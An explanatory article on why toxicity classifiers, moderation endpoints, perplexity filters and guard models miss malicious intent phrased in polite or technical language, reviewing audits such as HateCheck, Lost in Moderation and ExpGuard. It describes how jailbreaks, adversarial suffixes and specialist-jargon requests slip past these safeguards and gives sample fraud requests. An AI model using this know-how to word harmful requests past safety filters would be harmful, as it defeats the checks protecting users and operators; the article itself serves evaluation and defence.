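# Why toxicity classifiers, perplexity filters and moderation endpoints miss disguised malicious intent

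## What do these tools check, and what is disguised intent?

Automated content screening uses software to decide which texts to block, hide or pass to a human reviewer. Publishers and social platforms run it on readers' comments. Chatbot companies run it on what users type and what the chatbot answers. Much of the software is free, and a developer can add it to a website or an AI product with a few lines of code.

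A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled comments to score how rude, insulting, threatening or obscene a text is. A moderation endpoint is a hosted service that scores or flags a text against each category of a provider's content policy. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, as it tends to do with machine-made gibberish. A guard model is a language model that judges whether a request or an answer breaks a written safety policy.

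Toxicity classifiers and moderation endpoints often catch slurs and threats, and perplexity filters often catch gibberish. All three often miss disguised intent, which is a harmful aim expressed in words that are not themselves offensive or alarming. An embezzler who writes to a chatbot in everyday accounting language has disguised his intent in this sense, even if he did not mean to.

### Wording and intent

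How offensive a text is and what its writer wants to achieve are separate questions, and every combination of answers occurs.

| | Harmless aim | Harmful aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive or alarming words** | A friendly message full of swearing: "Happy birthday, you daft old bastard, that party was bloody brilliant." | An open threat: "Come near my shop again and I'll break your legs." |
| **Ordinary words** | An ordinary question: "What time does the library close on Saturdays?" | A polite request to help conceal a fraud: "Could you please help me word a note so that the auditors don't ask about the missing money?" |

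A tool that measures wording separates the rows of this table, but the people who install it usually want to separate the columns, which differ by aim. This makes no difference for the threat, which has offensive words and a harmful aim, or for the library question, which has ordinary words and a harmless aim. But the tool wrongly flags the birthday message because its words are offensive, though its aim is harmless, and misses the harmful request about the auditors because its words are ordinary.

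Disguised intent takes different forms in posts and in requests. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) describe toxicity as ranging from slurs and explicit insults to implicit forms such as sarcasm and condescension, which they consider harder to annotate and detect. Implicit hate speech conveys hostility towards a group through implication, stereotype or irony, without slurs. It does harm when somebody reads it, whereas the harm from a request to an AI system depends on what the system answers and what the user does with the answer. Developers nevertheless use the same tools to check both.

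Some disguised intent can't be detected from the text alone, however well a tool analyzes it, because intent is a fact about the writer and the text is only evidence of it. The request about the missing money contains evidence that any bookkeeper would notice. But a student, a nervous finance director or an embezzler could ask how auditors choose which records to check in exactly the same words. If a filter passes the embezzler's question, a better filter given only that question would have passed it too. Other evidence, such as the rest of the conversation, might reveal the intent, but only if the tool receives it.

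### What goes in and what comes out

Detoxify is an open Python library from Unitary, a company that works on harmful online content. It gives a piece of text separate scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and, in two of the three main models, sexually explicit content. The models learned to imitate human ratings. Up to ten annotators rated each training comment from "Not Toxic" to "Very Toxic", according to how rude or hateful it was and how likely it was to make a reader leave the discussion. They did not rate what the writer was trying to bring about. Hanu and Thewlis warn in *Detoxify* that a comment containing swear words will probably score as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. They intend the library for research, for fine-tuning and for helping moderators find harmful content faster. Other developers have since built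 it into AI products. Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language* runs a Detoxify model on a chatbot's answers and by default removes any sentence in which a label scores above 0.5. Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner* checks the user's prompt with a model from the same family and the same default threshold.

Perspective API is a free hosted service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. It scores comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity and, on request, for other attributes such as insult, profanity and threat. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Detoxify's scale has almost the same wording because its training data come from competitions that Jigsaw ran. Perspective is used mainly on posts. Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day and said that some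 commenting platforms showed writers a warning before they posted, the *New York Times* used the scores to order its moderators' queue, and the gaming platform FACEIT used them to warn or ban players. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service receives no information about the sender, the target or the preceding conversation, so the same words get the same score everywhere. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's published documentation omits.

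A moderation endpoint checks for more than rude language. OpenAI's endpoint accepts text and images and returns an overall flag and, for each category, a yes or no and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The categories include hate, violence, self-harm and advice on illicit acts, so the phrase "how to shoplift" falls within its scope although no word in it is offensive. A developer can send it any text, including users' posts, or request scores alongside a chatbot's reply, in which case the service checks both the prompt and the reply. The chatbot generates its reply regardless of the scores, and when it streams the reply word by word, the scores arrive only after the full text is ready. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It adds that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, so a text can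 match a category even when its aim is protective.

A perplexity filter uses a language model to score how unexpected a text is. Fluent prose scores low and gibberish scores high, and the filter flags any text that scores above a set value. Researchers adopted the idea as a defence against adversarial suffixes, which are machine-optimised strings, usually unreadable, that an attacker adds to a request to make a model comply. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested one version that scores the whole prompt and another that scores it in short chunks, so that a long fluent passage cannot mask a short stretch of gibberish. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documents a ready-made version that uses the language model GPT-2 large to score the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words. The filter can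 also check material that an assistant retrieves, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests against instructions planted in emails. A perplexity filter does not represent what a text is about, so a fluent recipe for soup and a fluent plan for a burglary can get similar scores.

A guard model checks a user's request, an AI system's answer or both against a safety policy. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes such models as monitors that block or flag content without changing the main model, and presents one for finance, health care and law, where understanding a request may depend on knowing the technical terms. Developers using open models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma supply the policy as part of the input. Hartmann and colleagues consider this better than a fixed definition of toxicity, but observe that it lets whoever writes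 the policy choose the definition. Unlike a toxicity scale, a policy can mention the user's purpose, so a guard model can at least be instructed to assess it.

### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool like this. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

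Research loses more than a filter, because so many researchers used Perspective as a measuring instrument. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for testing detection methods, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discourse, and 29 to filter language models' training data, while 18 were critiques. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun the scores behind those results or reproduce benchmarks that rely on live scoring.

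Comparisons over time were already unreliable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving researchers version numbers to cite. Hartmann and colleagues describe how another team used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a large set of text openings for testing whether language models produce toxic continuations. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark.

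To preserve some of Perspective's output, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The archive contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts. Researchers can use it to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those snippets, but not to score new text. Detoxify is not an independent replacement for Perspective, because it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

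Their position paper argues for publicly governed tools. They concede that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. Evidence about disguised intent calls for the same caution, since a tool may have many published failures simply because outsiders could test it.

### How to read a detection result

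A tool flags a text when the text's score is above a set threshold. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* explains that, for its own filter, a higher threshold lets more harmful content through, but the flagged content is more likely to be harmful. Many users keep the default threshold. According to Hartmann and colleagues, research with Perspective used ad hoc thresholds, such as 0.7, and often didn't report them.

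Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Hardly any real comment section has that mix, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of harm. Thresholds can also become outdated, and OpenAI warns that policies based on its category scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

The usual performance measures are based on counts of a tool's decisions. Suppose a tool that responds mostly to offensive words screens the 10,000 messages a chatbot receives in a day. In this invented example, 100 of the messages are harmful, and 80 of those are politely worded.

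| Messages | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, openly worded | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmful, politely worded | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Harmless | 30 | 9,870 | 9,900 |
| All | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the tool flags: 20 of 100, or 20 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful: 20 of 50, or 40 per cent.
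- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the tool flags: 30 of 9,900, or about 0.3 per cent.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.27. It stays low if either of the two is low.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, looks much better. The tool is right about 20 harmful and 9,870 harmless messages, an accuracy of 98.9 per cent. But a program that never flagged anything would reach 99 per cent, because 99 in every 100 messages are harmless. On such traffic, a tool can miss four in five harmful messages, including 78 of the 80 polite ones, and still have an accuracy that looks excellent in a product description.

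Recall can also mislead, because it depends on how the harmful messages in the test are worded. If the people who test this tool collect only openly worded harmful messages, they will measure a recall of 90 per cent (18 of 20). If they collect only polite ones, they will measure 2.5 per cent (2 of 80) with the same tool and threshold. A recall figure therefore means little without a description of the harmful messages used in the test.

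Some published scores don't depend on a threshold. Hanu and Thewlis report an average AUC of 98.64 per cent across the labels for Detoxify's original model. For a single label, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen comment with that label scores higher than a randomly chosen comment without it. The figure shows that the model agrees closely with the annotators about rude, threatening or obscene comments. It is not evidence about fraud requests, because a low score would be correct for a polite one on that test.

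Precision changes with the share of harmful texts in the traffic, even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same. One of NVIDIA's two checks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and so flags long, fluent prompts. At the default threshold, it caught 31.19 per cent of jailbreaks and flagged 7.44 per cent of other prompts. At those rates, about 81 per cent of its flags would be right in a test set split evenly between the two. In traffic with one jailbreak per hundred prompts, about 4 per cent would be right, and a reviewer would read about 24 harmless prompts for every jailbreak found. The true false positive rate may be somewhat lower, because NVIDIA found mislabelled examples among the false positives.

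NVIDIA's other check, which detects gibberish at either end of a prompt, performed far better. It caught 49 of 50 machine-optimised attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.04 per cent. But the recall deserves little weight, because NVIDIA set the default threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 attacks, which all but guaranteed that the filter would catch nearly all of them.

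## Why do toxicity classifiers catch slurs and miss hostility without them?

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled, so what it misses depends on the question the labellers answered and on which words happened to appear in the comments they read. Detoxify is a clear example of both influences because Unitary published its code and models and trained the models on public data.

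### How Detoxify turns a comment into scores

Jigsaw ran three competitions on the data-science site Kaggle between 2018 and 2020, and Unitary trained one Detoxify model on the data from each. According to *unbiased toxic roberta*, Unitary's documentation page for one of the models, the "original" model was trained on Wikipedia comments. The "unbiased" model was trained on Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites. The "multilingual" model was trained on both and covers seven languages.

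VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that almost 9,000 people rated one of Jigsaw's datasets and that most comments had 3 to 10 raters. If 7 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a system trained on those ratings might predict a 70 per cent likelihood that a reader will find it toxic.

If only two in ten readers recognise a coded insult, its correct score on that scale is about 0.2, well below the default threshold of 0.5 in the Guardrails AI and Protect AI filters. Both filters would pass the insult even if the model predicted the ratings perfectly.

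Raters who read a comment on its own may also not know what it replies to. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, people judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they had the context. Labels collected without it therefore leave out some of the hostility in a conversation.

Each Detoxify model is a transformer, a type of neural network, that another company had already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. The original model builds on Google's BERT and the unbiased one on Facebook's RoBERTa. Unitary then trained the networks further on the rated comments, a process known as fine-tuning. A finished model scores a comment in four steps:

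1. The program splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers.
2. The layers of the network repeatedly adjust each token's numbers according to the other tokens. "Kill" ends up with different numbers in "kill the lights" and in a threat.
3. A final layer combines the numbers into one raw value, z, for each label, such as insult or threat.
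4. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts each raw value into a score between 0 and 1. A raw value of 0 gives 0.5, a value of 4 gives about 0.98, and a value of −4 gives about 0.02.

Fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights to bring these scores closer to the raters' labels. The classifier can learn to use anything in the text that helps predict those labels. The writer's purpose influences training only if it affected how rude or hateful the raters found the comment.

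### Why a polite fraud request is correctly "not toxic"

Suppose Jigsaw's raters had read the request for a note that keeps auditors from asking about missing money. The request is courteous and would not drive anyone out of a discussion, so the raters would be right to label it "Not Toxic". A score near zero accurately predicts that label, but the label doesn't measure whether the request is malicious.

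A larger network, or a million more comments labeled the same way, would not solve this. Either might make the classifier better at predicting the raters' answer, but the raters consider the embezzler's request not toxic, so an improved classifier could give it an even lower score.

Implicit hate speech, such as a mildly worded stereotype, can easily drive people out of a discussion, so Jigsaw's definition of toxicity covers it. If most readers would recognise the hostility, a low toxicity score is an error that better training data might correct.

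There is some evidence that classifiers can learn to catch hostility without slurs. Gunturi, Ding and Rho (2023), in *ToxVis*, fine-tuned several networks on 14,473 posts labelled as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. On posts held back for testing, RoBERTa reached an F1 score of 0.848 and BERT 0.750. Unitary used the same two networks, so network design does not seem to be the main obstacle. But this was a small workshop demonstration, and the test posts came from the same collections as the training posts. The paper also gives only one F1 score per model, so a strong result on explicit hate could hide a weak one on implicit hate.

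Relabelling comments would help less with detecting fraud, because comments on news articles rarely include requests for help with embezzlement. A classifier for harmful requests needs examples of such requests, and ExpGuard's developers assembled their own for that guard model.

### How words become shortcuts

Even when the label suits the task, a classifier can give the right answer for a poor reason. If most of the training comments that contain a word are toxic, that word alone predicts the label fairly well. The classifier can then reduce its training error by relying on the word, whatever the rest of the comment means. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

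A simplified scoring system shows what can go wrong, though no real classifier works exactly like this. The system adds 5 points for "stupid" and 3 for "gay", subtracts 2 for "lovely" and 1 for "healthy", and ignores every other word. It flags any text that scores 3 points or more.

| Sentence | Points | Toy decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was stupid to leave my keys in the door." | 5 | Flag | Pass |
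| "My gay cousin is getting married on Saturday." | 3 | Flag | Pass |
| "This was a lovely, healthy town before those families came." | −3 | Pass | Flag, if "those families" means an ethnic group |

The toy score gets all three sentences wrong, but its points could still fairly summarize its training data. Commenters who write "stupid" are often insulting somebody, while those who write "lovely" usually aren't. On thousands of ordinary comments, the points might give mostly correct answers. They fail when a harmless writer uses a word that is common in insults, or when a hostile writer uses only words that usually appear in harmless comments.

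A transformer does not give each word a fixed toxicity score, because it adjusts its representation of a word according to the words around it. But a single word can still decide the outcome. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* illustrates its warning about swear words and insults with the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay", which scores 99.70 per cent for toxicity. Without "stupid", it scores 0.05 per cent, so that one word multiplies the model's estimated odds of toxicity by more than half a million.

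Detoxify can still give a high score to a sentence that contains no insulting words. Unitary reports 91.41 per cent for "Women are not as smart as men". The model must have learned something about the combination of words, perhaps because the stereotype is so common that versions of it occur in the training comments. This result is weak evidence that the model would recognise less familiar stereotypes. The developers caution, in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, that the models work well on text similar to their training data and will probably fail on unfamiliar kinds of toxic language.

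### How identity terms became evidence of toxicity

Classifiers treat some inoffensive words as signs of toxicity. In 2017, users of Perspective found that it gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87 per cent and "I am a woman who is deaf" 77 per cent. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, looked for the cause of such scores in Jigsaw's training data. They used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and an older type of neural network than the transformers in Detoxify.

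The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 per cent of all comments, so a comment containing it was about six times as likely to be toxic as average. In the team's test sample, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, about 58 per cent of those containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that flagged every one of them would be right more often than not, but it would also flag harmless comments such as "I am a gay man".

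To find out whether the data had caused the problem, the team trained three versions of the same network, ten times each:

- The baseline learned from the original comments.
- A corrected version also received 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected identity terms harmlessly. The team matched these passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be shorter.
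- A control version received 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles, in case any extra text would have helped.

The team then tested all three on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting different identity terms into the same templates. A fair classifier would have a similar false positive rate for every term. The differences between terms were 29 per cent smaller in the corrected version than in the baseline, and about 5 per cent larger in the control. On ordinary comments, the corrected version did about as well as the baseline, with an AUC of 0.959 against 0.960.

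So the same network could treat identity terms more evenly once it had been trained on enough harmless uses of them. But the added passages were harmless, so they did not teach it to recognise hostility, which would have required examples of hostile text without the usual terms.

The test was also limited to 51 hand-picked identity terms, and its templates were much simpler than real comments. Later, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw introduced a large set of real online comments labeled with the groups they mention, and used it to look for subtler bias in public models. Detoxify's unbiased model comes from the Jigsaw competition on this problem. Unitary gave extra weight in training to comments with identity labels and found less bias on harmless sentences that mention a group.

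### What HateCheck found when the words stayed the same

A classifier that relies on particular words should fail when a hateful sentence and a harmless one both contain them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* around such pairs. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and wrote 3,728 short cases for 29 tests. Eighteen of the tests each cover one type of hateful sentence, such as threats or hate containing a slur, and the other eleven use harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. Five annotators checked every case, and the team dropped any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

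The team ran the cases through Perspective in December 2020 and through SiftNinja, a commercial filter from Two Hat, in January 2021. They also tested two BERT models they fine-tuned on different collections of tweets. The table shows the percentage of cases that Perspective and the BERT models classified correctly in some of the tests.

| Test | Right answer | Perspective | BERT models |
|---|---|---|---|
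| Openly dehumanising statements | Hateful | 98.6 | 91.4 and 80.7 |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 85.0 | 71.4 and 61.4 |
| Hate containing a slur | Hateful | 66.0 | 60.4 and 41.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Harmless | 28.4 | 39.5 and 33.3 |
| Hate containing profanity | Hateful | 100.0 | 82.9 and 72.9 |
| Profanity without hate | Harmless | 98.0 | 99.0 and 100.0 |
| Hateful statements turned round by a negation | Harmless | 3.8 | 12.8 and 12.0 |
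| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6 | 26.6 and 32.9 |

The profanity results suggest that a classifier does more than match rude words. Perspective flagged every hateful sentence containing profanity but only 2 per cent of the harmless ones. However, it also flagged nearly all the negated statements, such as a sentence saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on keywords in at least some contexts.

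Perspective also did better on implicit derogation than on hate containing a slur, contrary to the usual complaint about toxicity classifiers. This may be partly because the team used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, not its general toxicity score, which might have caught more of the slurs. The implicit cases were also fairly easy to recognise, because they averaged about nine words, like the rest of the test, and their templates named the group under attack. Perspective still missed 15 per cent of them, compared with 1 to 4 per cent of openly derogatory statements. SiftNinja missed all 140 implicit cases, but it also missed 91 per cent of the hateful cases overall, so its failure was not specific to implicit wording.

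HateCheck leaves out much of the hostility that is hardest to detect. It excludes anything that depends on an earlier message, and it excludes humour because people disagree about which jokes are hateful. The HateCheck team also points out that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023), Wen, Ke and colleagues found that widely used classifiers missed implicit toxicity written by language models far more often than they missed the examples in older test sets.

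### How five commercial services did

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, carried out a much larger audit. In 2024 they sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. They took the texts from four datasets:

- **Civil Comments** contains readers' comments, mostly with explicit hostility. They average 48 words.
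- **HateXplain** contains short posts, also mostly explicit.
- **SBIC**, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, contains real posts and concentrates on stereotypes and implicit hate.
- **ToxiGen** contains machine-written statements, most of them implicit.

The services return scores for different categories. For each dataset, the auditors picked the categories that best matched its labels and used the highest score. The table gives the miss rate, which is the percentage of hateful texts that a service passed, with the false positive rate in brackets.

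| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1 (7.5) | 20.0 (44.2) | 25.1 (12.9) | 51.9 (7.2) |
| Google | 1.8 (58.4) | 4.0 (76.8) | 22.4 (50.3) | 35.5 (39.1) |
| Microsoft | 28.1 (20.4) | 10.3 (61.2) | 42.0 (32.0) | 63.9 (16.4) |
| OpenAI | 25.6 (17.1) | 8.9 (41.1) | 53.4 (9.0) | 33.2 (5.6) |
| Perspective | 20.9 (3.3) | 20.6 (42.3) | 55.0 (21.8) | 75.4 (1.2) |

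Every service missed a larger share of the hateful texts in each implicit dataset than in either explicit one. Perspective missed about a fifth of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and three quarters of those in ToxiGen. Google's low miss rates don't show that it was better at telling hateful text from harmless text, because it also flagged so much harmless text. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, though half of the 400 were harmless.

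The 33.2 per cent miss rate that the audit reports for OpenAI's endpoint on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. The audit also reports that the endpoint classified about 70.3 per cent of the ToxiGen sample correctly. Half the sample was hateful and half harmless, so that accuracy and a false positive rate of 5.6 per cent imply a miss rate of about 54 per cent. The other four services' ToxiGen figures are internally consistent. If 54 per cent is correct, OpenAI's endpoint missed slightly more of the hateful statements than Amazon's service did.

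Perspective missed most of ToxiGen's hateful statements because their scores fell below the threshold, but it still usually scored them higher than harmless ones (AUC 82.9 per cent).

The comparison between datasets does not isolate the effect of implicit wording, because the datasets also differ in length, origin and definition of hate. The ToxiGen results are the least certain of the four. When the auditors read samples of the errors, they disagreed with ToxiGen's labels, or were unsure about them, more often than with HateXplain's. The pattern is more believable because it also appears in SBIC, which consists of real posts. The exact figures may be out of date, since Hartmann and colleagues list the OpenAI model under a date of March 2023 and describe the whole audit as a snapshot.

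### Which words drove the errors

The auditors used two methods to test how much single words affected the score. First, they swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". They used 34 such pairs of terms in about 35,000 sentence pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 compared with its counterpart. Terms for some other groups had small effects, and terms for Latino people often lowered the score. OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias overall.

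They then applied SHAP to texts that the services had misclassified. SHAP hides different combinations of words in a text, sends each version to the service and uses the changes in score to calculate how much each word contributed to it. Because this takes many queries, the team limited the analysis to ToxiGen and HateXplain, but it still needed more than a million queries.

Identity terms were prominent among the words that led services to flag harmless text, making up 26 of the 50 most influential words for Google's service. When services missed hateful text, pleasant words had often helped lower the score, as "lovely" does in the toy example.

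Two of the auditors also read 1,086 missed texts and sorted them by the likely reason for the miss. They attribute about 20 per cent of the misses to implicit hate speech and about 10 per cent to positive words, though their detailed counts give 19 to 28 per cent and 4 to 9 per cent, depending on the service. Another 15 to 22 per cent were hateful texts that the service apparently misclassified as neutral description. In 8 to 15 per cent, the writer used an unusual name for the group that the service did not recognise.

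The same counts suggest that the miss rates are somewhat overstated. For 19 to 30 per cent of the supposed misses, depending on the service, the coders either judged that the text was not hateful or could not decide whether it was or why the service had passed it. When the coders worked independently, their agreement was only moderate by the usual conventions, with a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

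Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely disproportionately on identity terms and so struggle with hateful text that contains none. The evidence for the reliance is good, because swapping a single term changed the scores. The link to missed hate is more of an inference. The SHAP analysis covered only errors, so it can't show how often the same words led to correct decisions, and the auditors did not test whether adding an identity term to a missed text would have made a service flag it.

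### Are words good enough for moderating comments?

Defenders of these classifiers can reasonably object that Jigsaw built them to sort comments, and that offensive words are good evidence that a comment is offensive. On this view, it's unfair to blame them for missing carefully disguised hate or fraud. A moderator with a long queue needs help finding the obvious cases quickly, and Unitary recommends Detoxify for much the same purpose.

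The Civil Comments results largely support this. Amazon's service missed 8.1 per cent of the hateful comments and flagged 7.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Perspective missed 20.9 per cent of the hateful comments but flagged only 3.3 per cent of the harmless ones. At those rates, Perspective would be useful to moderators of a comment section where 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic, as in Dixon's Wikipedia sample. It would find about four in five of the toxic comments, and about 72 per cent of its flags would be right.

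This was a favourable test, however. Jigsaw develops Perspective and published Civil Comments, so the test used familiar data. The auditors also kept only comments on which all annotators agreed. This probably excluded many of the difficult ones, because annotators tend to disagree about implicit hostility.

HateXplain is a harder test of the same claim. Its posts are mostly explicit, so words ought to be good evidence, but the services flagged between 41 and 77 per cent of the harmless ones. Perspective's AUC was 70.2 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent on Civil Comments. Identity terms are common in HateXplain, and Hartmann and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the sentences they drew from it for the swapping test were labelled hateful. The terms are therefore a good clue on average, but they can't distinguish the other 15 per cent. Words are useful evidence only where harmless writers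 tend to avoid them, which people can't do when they discuss their own identity or quote an insult to condemn it.

The objection therefore holds for a moderator's queue on a news site, provided that somebody checks the flags and nobody assumes an unflagged comment is friendly. It does not justify using the same classifier to screen requests to a chatbot, as Protect AI's scanner does. Someone who wants help with a crime has no reason to insult the chatbot, so we can infer very little about their intent from the absence of offensive words.

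## How well do the tools detect harmful requests in professional or technical language?

A harmful request in professional language can look innocent to anyone outside the profession. *ExpGuard* gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's recognised value to allow for risk. A lender that applies a 20 per cent haircut to bonds worth £1 million counts them as £800,000 of security. A high haircut signals that the assets are risky, so hiding it could mislead investors or lenders. A tool that doesn't recognise this meaning of the word can't detect what the writer wants to hide.

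ExpGuard, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, introduces a large test of harmful requests in professional or technical language and runs it on toxicity classifiers, moderation endpoints and guard models.

### How the ExpGuard team built its test

The team worked in four steps:

1. **Terms.** A program collected about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories and removed people, places and organisations. The language model GPT-4o then picked out terms that somebody could use in a harmful request, and three people voted on each one. This left 2,646 terms: 989 from finance, 1,012 from healthcare and 645 from law.
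2. **Prompts.** GPT-4o wrote harmful requests about each term, using Wikipedia's summary of it. For the shorter requests, the team told GPT-4o to avoid openly harmful keywords and use technical terms. GPT-4o also wrote harmless questions based on Wikipedia articles.
3. **Labels.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each explained their reading of a prompt and assigned it to one of 13 harm categories, such as fraud, or to "Unharmful". The team kept a prompt only if at least two of the three models chose the same category, which removed 4.8 per cent. It also removed near-duplicates and any prompt whose label contradicted its intended purpose.
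4. **Test set.** The team set aside 2,275 prompts for testing: 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal. For 1,188 of them, the test also includes a chatbot's answer. Bank employees checked the labels of the financial items.

### What the tools scored

The table gives F1 scores in per cent for classifying prompts. Azure AI Content Safety is Microsoft's moderation endpoint, and the last three tools are guard models. The three columns on the right give the same tools' scores on older public test sets.

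| Tool | Specialist prompts | OpenAI's moderation data | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.5 | 68.4 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Perspective API | 0.3 | 70.5 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.5 | 79.0 | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1 | 80.6 | 5.3 | 31.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3 | 79.2 | 59.8 | 51.4 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 72.0 | 98.7 | 88.7 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 77.3 | 99.2 | 86.1 |

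The team doesn't give precision or recall for the first four tools, but we can estimate recall from F1. If precision is perfect, recall equals F1 / (2 − F1). For Detoxify, with an F1 of 0.5 per cent, that is 0.005 / 1.995, or about 0.25 per cent. The assumption of perfect precision hardly matters, because a precision of 50 per cent would give about the same recall.

The team's published error rates for guard models imply that roughly 1,270 of the 2,275 prompts were harmful. Detoxify and OpenAI's endpoint therefore each caught about three harmful prompts, and Perspective caught about two. None of these three tools caught any harmful financial prompts.

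Checking the chatbot's answers instead of the requests worked no better. Detoxify, Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint each had an F1 of 0.6 per cent on the answers, and Azure's fell to 2.6 per cent. An answer that explains how to carry out a fraud can be as polite and technical as the request.

### Is the specialist vocabulary to blame?

The older test sets suggest that unfamiliar terms are only part of the explanation. OpenAI's moderation data consist of 1,680 texts labelled for sexual content, hate, violence, harassment, self-harm and more serious forms of some of these. Much of this material resembles what toxicity classifiers learned to recognise, and the labels don't include fraud. All four ready-made tools scored between 68 and 81 per cent on these texts.

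Researchers compiled HarmBench and WildGuardTest to test the safety of chatbots. The version of HarmBench used here has 239 requests, some for copyrighted text. Because every request is harmful, false alarms are impossible and recall can be calculated exactly from the F1 score. Detoxify caught 6 of the 239, and OpenAI's endpoint caught 12. WildGuardTest covers 13 kinds of risk, and about half its prompts are adversarial. The ready-made tools scored between 2 and 32 per cent on it.

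Detoxify missed nearly everything in both sets, even though neither concentrates on professional jargon. We would therefore expect a classifier trained to predict how rude a comment seems to score as Detoxify did on the specialist prompts, whether or not it understands the terms.

Some of the specialist prompts also state their aim openly. One asks how to manipulate import declarations to undervalue goods and pay less duty. A reader with no training in finance could recognise this as dishonest, but the three tools that caught no harmful financial prompts must have missed it.

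Muhaimin and Mastorakis (2025), in *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves*, found a similar failure on malicious prompts that were not written around specialist terms. They tested a hate-speech detector, the Detoxify model Toxic-BERT, and a simple statistical model that classifies prompts as malicious or harmless from the words they contain. All the prompts were malicious, so the reported accuracy figures, shown in the table in per cent, are the same as recall.

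| Dataset | Prompts | Hate-speech detector | Toxic-BERT | Word-count model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 14,500 | 12.17 | 28.81 | 72.61 |
| LLM-LAT harmful dataset | 4,948 | 0.81 | 2.57 | 12.31 |
| In-the-wild jailbreak prompts | 1,405 | 1.92 | 6.62 | 93.59 |
| Malicious LLM prompts v3 | 1,708 | 2.05 | 4.10 | 85.37 |
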